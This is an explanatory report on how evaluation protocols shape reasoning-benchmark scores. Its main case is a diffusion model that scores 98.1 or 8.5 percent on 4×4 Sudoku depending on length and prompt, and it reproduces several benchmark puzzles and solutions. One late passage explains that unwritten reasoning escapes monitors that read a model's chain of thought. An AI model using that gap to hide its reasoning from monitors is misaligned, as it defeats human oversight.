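# How generation length and prompt format change reported accuracy on Sudoku and other reasoning benchmarks

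## What an accuracy figure on a reasoning benchmark depends on

A reasoning benchmark is a set of problems with known answers that researchers use to measure how well a language model reasons. The problems may be school mathematics, programming exercises or logic puzzles. The usual result is an accuracy, the percentage of problems the model got right, which leaderboards list beside the model's name.

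An accuracy figure on a reasoning benchmark depends on the model and on how the researchers ran the test: how much text they let the model write, how they worded the question, and how they extracted the answer from the response. These choices can change the figure greatly. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that one unchanged model, Dream-7B-Instruct, scored 98.1 percent on small Sudoku puzzles under one set of conditions and between 2 and 14 percent under another.

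### Sudoku as a test

A Sudoku puzzle is a square grid in which some cells already hold digits, the clues, and the rest are blank. In the 4×4 version the solver fills the blanks with digits from 1 to 4 so that every row, every column and each of the four 2×2 boxes contains each digit exactly once. The 9×9 version familiar from newspapers works the same way with 81 cells, the digits 1 to 9 and nine 3×3 boxes. In both, the clues must stay as they are. Ou and colleagues print this 4×4 puzzle, with 0 for a blank, and its solution:

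```
Puzzle    Solution
0321      4321
0030      1234
0400      3412
2100      2143
```

The top row lacks only a 4, so the first cell must be 4. The top-right box already holds 2, 1 and 3, so its last cell, at the end of the second row, must also be 4. The remaining blanks can be filled the same way, without guessing.

Researchers like Sudoku partly because puzzles are easy to generate. A short program can fill a valid grid, erase some cells and confirm that only one solution remains. Erasing more cells usually makes the puzzle harder. Another short program can check the answer, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation is convincing.

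Sudoku is also attractive as a benchmark because an answer must meet many conditions at once. A 4×4 grid has twelve groups to satisfy (four rows, four columns and four boxes), a 9×9 grid has 27, and every cell belongs to three of them. An answer can therefore satisfy every row and still be wrong. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an answer by the language model Qwen2.5 7B in which each row contains the digits 1 to 4 once, but three of the four columns repeat a digit and four of the ten clues have changed.

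### Tokens, prompts and responses

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, a piece of a word or a single digit. Each model has its own rules for splitting text into tokens. If each digit and each line break is one token, the solved grid above takes 19 tokens (16 digits and three line breaks), and a solved 9×9 grid takes 89.

The prompt is the text that an evaluator gives the model. To avoid writing a separate prompt for each of several hundred puzzles, evaluators write a prompt template, a fixed wording and layout into which a program inserts each question. An example is "Solve this 4×4 Sudoku, where 0 marks a blank: [puzzle]".

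Some templates include solved examples before the real question. A test is few-shot if its prompt has such examples and zero-shot otherwise. For example, "Solve: 0001…" is a zero-shot prompt, while "Puzzle: 0321… Solution: 4321… Now solve: 0001…" is a few-shot prompt that researchers also call one-shot because it has one example.

Responses also differ in whether they include reasoning. A direct answer gives only the solution, for example "4321 1234 3412 2143". Written reasoning, which many papers call chain of thought, is text that the model produces before its final answer. For a Sudoku puzzle, it might begin "The top row lacks only a 4, so the first cell is 4" and continue until the grid is full. A direct answer to a 4×4 puzzle needs about twenty tokens, while written reasoning for the same puzzle can take hundreds, so an evaluator choosing between them also needs to consider generation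 length.

### How a model produces text, and what "generation length" means

Most language models are autoregressive: they write one token after another, left to right. Given the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The decoding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In symbols, the probability of a response x₁, x₂, …, x_N is a product of one factor per step,

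p(x₁, …, x_N) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1}),

where every factor is also conditional on the prompt. A response of n tokens takes n runs of the model, as Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, point out, and a token stays in place once the model has written it. If the first digit of a Sudoku answer is wrong, nothing later in the response can repair that digit, although a model that writes out its reasoning can still correct itself before it reaches the final grid.

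An autoregressive model stops generating when it produces an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a response, or when the response reaches a limit set by the evaluator. Generation length is therefore an upper limit for such a model, and it doesn't affect responses that finish earlier. A response that reaches the limit unfinished is truncated, and the cut may come before the final answer.

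*Diffusion Language Models Are Natively Length-Aware* (Rossi, Cirò and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way a diffusion language model generates text. The software places a row of masked positions after the prompt, each a placeholder for one token. In each pass, called a denoising step, the model predicts a token for every masked position at once, and the software keeps only some of the predictions, typically those with the highest confidence. The other positions stay masked for the next step. The software keeps one token per step with 256 initially masked positions and 256 steps, and eight per step with 512 positions and 64 steps.

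A model that can generate tokens in any order can fill in the last row of a Sudoku grid before the first, and each prediction can draw on tokens to the right as well as to the left. However, the evaluator has to fix the number of positions, called the generation length, before the first step. Rossi and colleagues used 256 for school mathematics, 512 for programming and 1,280 for a test of following instructions. Their model, LLaDA, fills any unused positions with end-of-sequence tokens.

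An autoregressive model that finishes a response in 60 tokens stops there whether the limit is 128 or 512, so raising the limit doesn't change the response if decoding is deterministic. A diffusion model takes all 128 or 512 positions as input from the first denoising step, including the 68 or 452 that a 60-token response leaves unused. Changing the length can therefore alter every response, including those that would have fit in the old length.

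Kuleshov and colleagues describe block diffusion, now the mainstream way to avoid the fixed size. The model produces blocks of tokens from left to right, using denoising only inside each block, and can keep adding blocks until the response is complete. But LLaDA and Dream, the models in this report's Sudoku results, fill in tokens on a canvas of fixed size, and *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that typical decoding software for diffusion models still assumes a fixed maximum length.

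### Accuracy as a function of two things

Everything about a test except the model is the evaluation protocol. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses the term for all the procedures of an evaluation, including the choice of test items, the format of prompts, the way of querying the model and the scoring. For Sudoku it is convenient to split the protocol into five parts and write

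A(model, protocol), where protocol = (puzzles, prompt, length, decoding, scoring).

The accuracy A is the share of puzzles for which the scoring rule accepts the model's response. "Decoding" covers the settings that turn the model's probabilities into tokens. One is temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of token. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Diffusion models add more settings, such as the number of denoising steps and the rule for which positions to fill first. When chance affects the output, A is the average share over many runs, and a single run only estimates it. The Network warns that outputs can vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider groups requests on its machines.

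A published accuracy figure depends on the test protocol as well as the model, so a reader who doesn't know the protocol cannot repeat the test or say what the score would be under other conditions. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in public records and found no token limit for 95.6 percent of them and no temperature for 93.9 percent. Their corpus comes from leaderboards, evaluation software and community contributions, so a limit that appears in a paper's appendix may still count as missing. Even so, someone who looks up a score in the usual places will rarely find the test conditions beside it. NIST, the US standards agency, acknowledges in its January 2026 notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

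The notation also makes clear what goes wrong when someone subtracts one published score from another. Suppose one paper tests model M₁ under protocol P₁ and another tests M₂ under P₂. The gap between the two scores splits exactly into two parts:

A(M₁, P₁) − A(M₂, P₂) = [A(M₁, P₁) − A(M₂, P₁)] + [A(M₂, P₁) − A(M₂, P₂)].

The first bracket compares the two models under the same protocol. The second is the difference between M₂'s scores under the two protocols. Suppose the published scores are 80 percent for M₁ under P₁ and 60 percent for M₂ under P₂, and M₂ would have scored 85 percent under P₁. The first bracket is then −5 points and the second is +25. M₁'s apparent lead of 20 points comes entirely from the difference in protocol, and M₁ is the weaker model under P₁. Readers can't tell this from the two published scores, because neither paper measured M₂ under P₁.

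So two scores compare two models only if the protocol is the same or there is reason to believe that the second bracket is close to zero. For example, if every response of an autoregressive model ended by itself within 300 tokens and the decoding involved no chance, limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens give the same score. More often, the size of the second bracket is unknown. Ye and colleagues tested several models under one protocol, with eight solved examples in the Sudoku prompt, and reported 81 percent for Dream, 46 for LLaDA and 21 for Qwen2.5 7B. Those three scores can be compared with each other. Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models*, ran a zero-shot Sudoku test and reported 75 percent for Dream and 46 for LLaDA. Dream's six extra points in the first test can't safely be credited to the solved examples, since other parts of the protocol may also have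 differed. LLaDA's identical scores don't prove that the examples didn't help it, because another difference could have cancelled their effect.

Sources disagree about scores often enough to be a concern. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold. The threshold does not account for random variation between runs, so some of these gaps may be noise. Most results could not be compared this way, because 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party.

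Models can be evaluated under the same protocol with different settings, as long as the rule for choosing those settings is the same. The Network's guide recommends keeping the scoring the same throughout but choosing prompts and decoding settings to fit the purpose of the evaluation, since a prompt that suits a model badly is a poor test of what that model can do. Bertolani and colleagues took this approach and reported each model's peak accuracy across the denoising steps and block structures they tried. An evaluator who tries twenty configurations for one model and two for another biases the comparison, even if the prompt is identical.

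Someone who sits down to test a model on Sudoku has these choices to make, in roughly this order:

1. Whether to measure direct answers or written reasoning.
2. How many tokens to allow, as an upper limit for an autoregressive model or a preset size for a diffusion model, and with which decoding settings.
3. How to word the prompt, how many solved examples to include, and how to lay out the grid.
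4. Which puzzles to use, how a program should find the answer in the response, and what counts as correct.
5. Which earlier scores the result can stand beside, and which settings to publish with it.

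## The same model scored 98 percent and 8.5 percent on Sudoku

Dream-7B-Instruct is a diffusion language model with seven billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Ye and colleagues released both the base model and this Instruct version, which they trained further on 1.8 million pairs of instructions and responses.

Ou and colleagues trained Dream-7B-Instruct with a new method of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. As a baseline, they measured how well the original model solved 4×4 Sudoku. In their main results, it scored 9.3 percent with a generation length of 128 tokens, 2.1 percent with 256 and 14.0 percent with 512, an average of 8.5 percent. In an appendix, the same model scored 98.1 percent with a generation length of 24 tokens and a different prompt.

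Ou and colleagues call the appendix test's conditions, which follow Ye and colleagues' tests of Dream, the Dream setting. They call the main test's conditions the d1 setting, after *d1* (Zhao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which introduced them to test its own method of training diffusion models to reason.

The gap is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of puzzles. If a model solves a share p of n randomly chosen puzzles, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). Zhao and colleagues tested on 256 generated puzzles, and Ou and colleagues based their Sudoku evaluation on the d1 code. With 256 puzzles and a score of 8.5 percent, the standard error is 1.7 points, while the gap between the settings is 89.6 points. The variation within the d1 setting is also unlikely to be due to chance, since the difference between 2.1 percent at 256 tokens and 14.0 percent at 512 is about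 five times its standard error.

Dream-7B-Instruct did well at the longer lengths on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ou and colleagues measured 75.8, 81.3 and 80.7 percent accuracy at 128, 256 and 512 tokens. That test used a different prompt and twice as many denoising steps for a given length, so it doesn't isolate what went wrong on Sudoku, but it does show that the model could write a correct solution of ordinary length to another kind of problem.

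Ou and colleagues put the d1 results in the main text because, in their view, that setting better reflects multi-step reasoning. The d1 setting also left their training far more room to raise the score than one where the model already solved nearly every puzzle. But someone who read only the main results would conclude that Dream could hardly solve a small Sudoku before training.

### The two protocols side by side

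Ou and colleagues print the prompt for each setting. Both prompts are one-shot, but they have little else in common.

| | Dream setting | d1 setting |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of the puzzle | Four lines of four digits | One string of 16 digits |
| Statement of the rules | One sentence | An introduction and a list of four rules |
| Solved example | Puzzle and solution, four lines each | Puzzle and solution, each as a string and as a drawn grid |
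| Expected reply | Four lines of digits, as in the example | Reasoning in one pair of tags, then a 16-digit string in another |
| Generation length | 24 tokens | 128, 256 or 512 tokens |
| Dream-7B-Instruct | 98.1% | 9.3%, 2.1%, 14.0% |

The tags are labels in angle brackets that mark where a part of the reply begins and ends. The d1 prompt requires a "step-by-step solving process" inside the reasoning tags and a complete string, with no spaces or separators, inside the answer tags. The prompt for the Dream setting has no such instructions. It first describes the model as an assistant skilled at Sudoku, then gives the rules and an example input grid with its output grid. It ends with a second input grid and the word "Output:", so the obvious continuation is another grid.

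The solved example in the d1 prompt goes straight from the puzzle to the solution, so a model has to produce reasoning without having been shown any. In the Dream setting, the example shows exactly the kind of reply the model should give.

Ou and colleagues' Dream prompt also differs from the original test. Its wording is almost identical to the question that Ye and colleagues print, but Ye and colleagues put eight solved examples before the question and tested the base model. They published no Sudoku score for Dream-7B-Instruct. Ou and colleagues' 98.1 percent is therefore a new measurement under similar conditions, and it can't be used to check the 81.0 percent that Ye and colleagues reported for the base model.

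The number of denoising steps may also have differed between the settings. For Sudoku, Ou and colleagues filled in two tokens per step, so a 256-token response took 128 steps. They give no separate figure for the 24-token test in their appendix. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, ran Dream with its published settings and used 24 steps for 24 tokens, or one token per step. If Ou and colleagues did the same, the model had twice as many steps per token in the appendix as in the main test. When the model fills in two tokens at once, it chooses each without taking the other into account, so two Sudoku digits that are each plausible may clash.

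### One puzzle in both formats

The d1 prompt that Ou and colleagues print ends with the puzzle 1240300020140100. It has eight clues and eight blanks. Here are the puzzle and its solution in the two layouts:

```
d1 setting
Puzzle      1240300020140100
Solution    1243342123144132

Dream setting
Puzzle      Solution
1240        1243
3000        3421
2014        2314
0100        4132
```

Both formats have the same digits in the same order, so the puzzle and its solution are the same. A person would find the four lines easier to work with because the cells of each column line up vertically. In the string, the third column is the 3rd, 7th, 11th and 15th digits.

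A solver can fill this grid without guessing. Written out as briefly as is reasonable, the reasoning might run:

> Row 1 lacks 3, so its last cell is 3. Row 3 lacks 3, so its second cell is 3. Column 1 lacks 4, so row 4 starts with 4. The top-left box lacks 4, so the second cell of row 2 is 4. Row 2 still lacks 1 and 2, and column 3 already has a 1, so row 2 ends with 2, 1. Row 4 still lacks 2 and 3, and column 3 now has a 2, so row 4 ends with 3, 2.

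In the Dream setting, the reply contains none of this, only the four solved lines. Any solved 4×4 grid in this layout takes about 19 tokens, and the five remaining positions are too few to explain even one step of the solution.

In the d1 setting, the reply must contain the reasoning, the 16 digits and four tags. If each tag takes three tokens (the opening bracket, the word and the closing bracket), the tags and digits take 12 + 16 = 28 tokens, which is more than 24 even without any reasoning. If the model's vocabulary had a single token for each tag, they would take 20 tokens, leaving four for reasoning. The short explanation above is about 100 tokens if every word, digit and punctuation mark counts as one. With the tags and answer, the whole reply is about 130 tokens, slightly more than the shortest length in the d1 setting.

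Models tend to write more than that when they have the space. *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct on Sudoku in a similar format with written reasoning. Its replies, not counting unused positions, averaged 111 tokens at a generation length of 128, 232 at 256 and 448 at 512.

So an evaluator can't use the d1 prompt with a generation length of 24, because a complete reply wouldn't fit. They can raise the length from 24 to 256 for a four-line answer, which would leave about 237 positions unused.

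### LLaDA's scores vary from paper to paper

LLaDA-8B has been tested on Sudoku more often than Dream, and its scores are just as hard to summarize in one number. The table lists results for LLaDA, Dream and the autoregressive model Qwen2.5 7B, all without any training on Sudoku. The models were asked for direct answers in the 24-token column and for written reasoning in the other columns. Ou and colleagues report that Ye and colleagues' test had a 24-token limit.

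| Model | Source | Solved examples | 24 tokens | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Zhao and colleagues | None | – | 11.7 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Ou and colleagues | One | – | 24.8 | 16.2 | 6.0 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Wang and colleagues | Three | – | 5.7 | 27.7 | 26.2 |
| LLaDA 8B base | Ye and colleagues | Eight | 46.0 | – | – | – |
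| Dream-7B-Instruct | Ou and colleagues | One | 98.1 | 9.3 | 2.1 | 14.0 |
| Dream 7B base | Ye and colleagues | Eight | 81.0 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | Ye and colleagues | Eight | 21.0 | – | – | – |

At 256 tokens, LLaDA-8B-Instruct scored 6.7, 16.2 and 27.7 percent in three papers. These scores rise with the number of solved examples in the prompt, but at 128 tokens the prompt with three examples gave the lowest of the three scores. This makes it hard to attribute the differences to the examples.

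The number of examples in the prompt may not explain why Zhao and colleagues' results differ from those of Ou and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues describe their test as zero-shot, while Ou and colleagues print a prompt with one example but call it "d1-style". The two groups may have used the same prompt and counted differently, for instance if one treated an example inside the fixed instructions as part of the instructions. Both papers describe the same decoding method, which fills in two tokens per step, works from left to right in blocks of 32 tokens and always takes the most probable token. Neither paper explains why the scores differ by 13.1 points at 128 tokens but by only half a point at 512.

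Wang and colleagues changed both the prompt and the test set. LLaDA-8B-Instruct scored below 7 percent at 256 tokens without examples, and they judged that it struggled to interpret the questions, so they added three solved puzzles with the reasoning written out. They changed the test set because a 4×4 Sudoku has only 288 possible solved grids, and a model trained on many puzzles could memorise them all. They set aside 88 of the solutions for testing and drew two or three puzzles for each, 256 in total. This precaution matters for models trained on Sudoku, but LLaDA-8B-Instruct was not trained on Sudoku, so for that model it means only that the puzzles differed from those in the earlier papers.

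The examples may explain why the score was so much lower at 128 tokens than at 256. Each example reply contains the puzzle copied row by row, the blanks filled in one at a time, the finished grid, and then the answer as a string. Counted the same way as before, the first example's reply takes well over 200 tokens, so a reply that follows this pattern fits in 256 tokens but not in 128. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and a model can shorten its reply when it has less space.

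LLaDA, like Dream, scored higher with direct answers than with written reasoning. Its base version scored 46.0 percent in Ye and colleagues' test, well above all nine scores of the Instruct version with written reasoning. This comparison is looser than the one for Dream because the model version changed along with the protocol. Instruction tuning could have made LLaDA worse at Sudoku, though nothing in the four papers suggests that it did.

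Similarly, instruction tuning may not explain all of the 17-point gap between Dream's base model (81.0 percent) and its Instruct model (98.1 percent). The base model had eight solved examples and the Instruct model had one, and the two groups may have used different puzzles.

### The better model depends on the protocol

Ye and colleagues tested Dream and LLaDA under the same protocol, and Dream led by 35 points. In Ou and colleagues' d1 setting, LLaDA averaged 15.7 percent and Dream averaged 8.5. LLaDA led by 15.5 points at 128 tokens and 14.1 at 256, but Dream led by 8 points at 512.

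A researcher choosing between the two models for puzzle solving could therefore defend either choice with published scores. Part of the reversal may come from the model versions, since Ye and colleagues compared base models and Ou and colleagues compared Instruct models. Decoding may also contribute. In the d1 setting, Ou and colleagues had LLaDA work through blocks of 32 tokens from left to right at temperature zero, whereas Dream could fill in any position in the whole response at a temperature of 0.1. They followed the usual practice for each model, so the LLaDA and Dream scores come from different procedures.

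The table gives only one score for Qwen2.5 7B, 21.0 percent, so we can't tell how much it would change under another protocol. Ye and colleagues trained Dream starting from Qwen2.5's weights and took the large difference between their scores as evidence that diffusion models are better at planning. Their test supports a narrower claim, that Dream is much better at giving a Sudoku solution directly. The test gave Qwen2.5 no space to work out the puzzle before it had to fill in the first cell.

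### What caused the gap

The 98.1 percent shows that Dream-7B-Instruct could reliably solve 4×4 Sudokus, at least for the puzzles in that test. The d1 setting also required it to read the grid from a string, write out reasoning, fill a longer response and put the answer in the right form. Its 8.5 percent there measures how often it solved the puzzles under those demands, not whether it could solve small Sudokus at all. The low score is the relevant one for someone who wants to use a model that way.

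The comparison doesn't show which of these demands lowered the score. Between the two tests, Ou and colleagues changed the generation length, the request for reasoning, the wording of the rules, the layout of the puzzle, the layout of the answer and the form of the solved example. The number of denoising steps per token, the puzzles and the scoring rule may also have changed. The puzzles printed in the two prompts look about equally hard, with eight blanks in one and nine in the other, but one puzzle from each test is weak evidence about the rest.

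In the d1 setting, Ou and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and varied the generation length, and Dream scored between 2.1 and 14.0 percent. The best of these scores is 84 points below the score in the Dream setting. If length alone caused the gap, nearly all of the drop would have to occur between 24 and 128 tokens, with little further loss from 128 to 512. That is possible, but the scores at the three longer lengths give no particular reason to expect it.

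Wang and colleagues' work suggests that the prompt can change accuracy a great deal at a fixed generation length. LLaDA-8B-Instruct's accuracy at 256 tokens rose from below 7 percent to 27.7 percent when the prompt included three examples with reasoning. That gain of at least 20 points is still less than a quarter of the gap between Dream's two scores, and it was measured on a different model.

The most useful missing number is Dream's score with the short prompt and a generation length of 256. If it were 95 percent, extra length would do almost no harm to direct answers, and the d1 prompt and the reasoning it calls for would have to explain the drop. If it were 5 percent, the longer response would be enough to ruin the result even with a prompt that suits the model. Either score would be consistent with everything Ou and colleagues report. The effects could also depend on each other, so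 that a long response is harmless with one prompt and harmful with another. No fixed share of the 89.6-point gap could then be attributed to length.

This case also doesn't show that written reasoning makes models worse at Sudoku. Dream might reason well with a better prompt, or with worked examples like those Wang and colleagues gave LLaDA. The results don't show how an autoregressive model would respond to the same changes, either.

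Trainin and colleagues later used the Dream protocol to test newer models on 100 Sudoku puzzles. They compared two diffusion models, Dream and DiffusionGemma (which is derived from Google's Gemma 4), with Gemma 4 itself and two Qwen models. The diffusion models did better, and DiffusionGemma did best. But Trainin and colleagues changed the models and kept Dream's few-shot approach, so their experiment can't separate the effects of length, wording and layout. They also caution that the models differ in size and training, and they don't treat the results as proof that diffusion itself caused the advantage.

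## Deciding whether to measure direct answers or written reasoning

Before setting a length or writing a prompt, an evaluator has to decide whether the model should give only the solution or also the reasoning that leads to it. A model can do well at one and badly at the other, as Dream-7B-Instruct did with scores of 98.1 and 8.5 percent.

A direct-answer test measures what a model can work out without writing out its reasoning. In a test with written reasoning, the model also has to write steps, keep them consistent with the clues and with each other, finish within the length limit and put the answer in the required form. A failure at any of these makes the response wrong. Suppose a model finishes 90 percent of its responses, reaches the right grid in 90 percent of those, and copies that grid correctly into its answer 90 percent of the time. It scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 percent, although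 it solved 81 percent of the puzzles. But written reasoning also lets the model record intermediate results and use them later, which matters for problems too long to solve in one go.

Ye and colleagues used direct answers to show that Dream could plan, by which they mean solving problems with several constraints or a specific goal. Besides the scores already mentioned, they reported 0.0 percent for LLaMA3 8B, an autoregressive model.

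Neither LLaMA3 nor Qwen2.5 had space to work out the puzzle in writing before answering. Trainin and colleagues point out that autoregressive models often write intermediate steps to compensate for generating from left to right, and that they need dedicated training to do this. With space to work, LLaMA3 might have solved some of the puzzles.

4×4 Sudoku is a poor test of multi-step reasoning for Dream, which already solves nearly every puzzle directly. Written steps can't improve its accuracy much, so the test mostly measures whether Dream can write them and still get the right answer. The multi-step reasoning that Ou and colleagues wanted to measure in the d1 setting is still important, because many problems are too long to answer directly and users often want to check the steps.

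### How a diffusion model computes in a 24-token reply

A 24-token reply has no room for an explanation, but a diffusion model can still solve a puzzle in stages. If it fills in one token per denoising step, it runs 24 times, and the input to each run includes the digits already placed.

The d1 prompt contains a puzzle with rows 1240, 3000, 2014 and 0100. The clues alone allow either 2 or 3 in the last cell of the fourth row. The first row lacks only a 3, so the model can place that digit early. The fourth column then has a 3, so the last cell of the fourth row must be 2. If the model fills both cells in the same step, it may put a 3 in each.

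An autoregressive model runs about as many times as a diffusion model on the same grid, but it has to fill in the cells in order. A diffusion model can start with the cells that the clues determine and leave the others until more of the grid is filled in.

Trainin and colleagues demonstrated this with small models that they trained to find paths. In their task, several arms extend from a central point, and the model has to list the points between the centre and the end of one arm. Every arm looks like a possible start from the centre, so picking the right one requires tracing it to its end. Working from the end to the centre requires no choice, because each point leads to only one next point. The diffusion model learned to fill in the path in this backwards order.

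This strategy depended on having enough steps. For paths of 20 points, the average accuracy per position was 99.96 percent with one token per step and 99.57 percent with two. It fell to 75.55 percent with four and 35.55 percent with eight. With eight, the model got only about 4 percent of the middle positions right. The experiment shows how a diffusion model can use its steps on a task it has trained for, but it doesn't establish that Dream fills in Sudoku grids this way.

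"Direct" describes the text of a response, and the amount of computation behind that text can vary. Ye and colleagues treat adding denoising steps as another way, besides written reasoning, to use more computation on a problem. On Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target, they could trade speed for quality by changing the number of steps. A diffusion model's direct-answer score should therefore be reported with its step count.

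### Training gains that appear in one test and not in the other

The choice of test also affects conclusions about training. Ou and colleagues compared three reinforcement learning methods on Sudoku: diffu-GRPO, which Zhao and colleagues introduced with d1; wd1, a later method; and their own, ESPO.

In diffu-GRPO and ESPO, the model writes a group of responses to the same puzzle, six in these experiments, and a program gives each response a reward. The training then makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. For response i, the difference is

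Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R₆)/6.

If two of the six responses earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.33. The two good responses get +0.67 and the other four get −0.33.

The update also requires the probability of each response, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model. Diffu-GRPO approximates it one token at a time, ignoring the other tokens in the response. ESPO uses a single estimate for the whole response. Both methods base the reward on the finished response, so the model gets no separate credit for each good step.

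These are the results in the d1 setting, in percent. The last column gives the gain over the same model's average before training, which was 8.5 for Dream and 15.7 for LLaDA.

| Model and training | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream + diffu-GRPO | 64.4 | 69.7 | 51.1 | 61.7 | +53.2 |
| Dream + wd1 | 29.5 | 39.2 | 30.3 | 33.0 | +24.5 |
| Dream + ESPO | 71.7 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 71.8 | +63.3 |
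| LLaDA + diffu-GRPO | 26.7 | 24.1 | 15.9 | 22.2 | +6.5 |
| LLaDA + wd1 | 22.6 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 23.1 | +7.4 |
| LLaDA + ESPO | 92.7 | 84.7 | 80.5 | 86.0 | +70.3 |

In the Dream setting, Dream scored 98.1 percent before training, 96.0 after diffu-GRPO and 98.0 after ESPO. Ou and colleagues trained all their models on responses of up to 256 tokens, so these scores appear to come from the same trained models as those in the table. Training did not improve the accuracy of direct answers, but in the d1 setting it turned a model that almost always failed into one that usually succeeded. ESPO's lead over diffu-GRPO is also smaller in the Dream setting, at two points instead of ten.

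The simplest explanation is that Dream could already solve the puzzles and training taught it to answer correctly in the long format. ESPO closed about 71 percent of the gap between Dream's two untrained scores. The trained model still scored 26 points lower in the long format than with direct answers, so the format still made it miss many puzzles that it could probably solve.

But the direct-answer test can't rule out that Dream also got better at solving the puzzles. Dream scored 98.1 percent before training, so a real gain in ability would hardly show. Harder puzzles, on which it gets perhaps half right directly before training, would give a clearer result. If the direct score on those rose with training, the model would have learned something about solving as well as about the format.

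The results for LLaDA are less clear. It scored 86.0 percent after ESPO, far above the 46.0 percent its base version scored with direct answers, so the training may have improved its solving too. But the two scores come from different model versions, and Ou and colleagues give no direct-answer score for LLaDA after training.

Ou and colleagues argue that LLaDA "discovered the strict logical rules of Sudoku" during training. They infer this from a change about 2,500 steps in, when the model's reward rose sharply, the training updates grew much larger, and its outputs moved quickly away from those of the original model.

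The same signals could have other causes. The model might have learned to return a complete 16-digit string, which would also raise the reward suddenly. It might have begun to memorise the 288 possible solutions. The prompt also states the rules, so the model had to apply them but not discover them. Testing direct answers shortly before and after the jump could distinguish better formatting from better solving, and testing on grids not used in training would check for memorisation.

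### Whether the written text does the work

If Dream can solve these puzzles without writing any reasoning, the reasoning in its longer responses may not produce the answer. Reading the responses is one way to investigate this. Ou and colleagues print two for Sudoku, both from LLaDA, one after training with diffu-GRPO and one after training with ESPO.

The diffu-GRPO response explains the rules and then makes seven statements about the clues. One puts a 4 in two cells of the second row, which no valid puzzle allows. Another describes a fifth row, although the grid has four. The response never works out the value of any blank cell. Its answer is three lines of five digits, 12340, 40221 and 30114, but the prompt required a string of 16 digits without zeros.

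The ESPO response first copies the puzzle into four rows: 3204, 0030, 1400 and 2001. It continues, "After trying different combinations, we find a valid solution", and gives the rows 3214, 4132, 1423 and 2341. This solution is correct and matches the final 16-digit string, but the response doesn't show any combinations being tried or explain how any digit was chosen.

Copying the puzzle into rows may have helped by lining up the columns. The text between that copy and the finished grid shows no steps toward solving the puzzle. LLaDA can fill in positions in any order within each block of 32 tokens, so it may have solved the grid while filling it in. Diffusion models produce direct answers in much the same way, so the long response may be a direct answer with other text around it.

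Two samples are weak evidence. Ou and colleagues chose one response for each method, and the diffu-GRPO model got about one puzzle in five right, so some of its other responses must have been better than the one they chose. A proper study would check several hundred responses and count how many derive each digit from the clues. It could also replace the text before the finished grid with filler of the same length and measure whether accuracy drops. If accuracy stayed the same, the content of the reasoning would not have been helping the model solve the puzzles.

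*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines coverage as whether written reasoning contains all the reasoning the model needed to produce its answer. The ESPO response has very little coverage. Safety researchers want direct-answer scores because they indicate how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous actions would miss this unwritten reasoning.

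### The same model with reasoning on and off

Some newer models have a setting that turns lengthy reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare the two modes without changing the model.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) comes close to a pure comparison of direct answers with reasoning. It tests language models on increasingly long inputs for simple tasks, such as deciding whether most bits in a string are 1 or adding two binary numbers. Each prompt contains three solved examples and an instruction to return only the answer.

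The scores were corrected for guessing. If a is the accuracy and b is the accuracy of always giving the best fixed answer, the corrected score is (a − b)/(1 − b). On a yes-or-no task where b is 50 percent, an accuracy of 75 percent becomes a score of 50 percent. A model counted as solving a task if it scored at least 90 percent at the largest input size, 128.

With reasoning off, the five models tested reliably solved only two kinds of task: checking whether every bit in a string is 1, and checking whether a list of connections contains a particular one. With the same prompts and medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks, but it still failed on binary addition, a task about nested brackets, and one that required checking three positions in a string. Some of the addition failures were responses that ran out of tokens, but excluding them would not have changed which tasks counted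 as solved.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on and off, using the same weights. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, turning reasoning on raised accuracy from 84.4 to 94.8 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 85.4 to 95.8 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose from 50.8 to 62.9 percent and from 57.4 to 69.5 percent, respectively.

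Althoubi measured these gains by comparing long written solutions with short ones. Qwen3 wrote about 6,300 tokens per problem on average with reasoning on, and still wrote about 1,400 with it off. The comparison didn't include direct answers, and the gap between those and long solutions could be larger.

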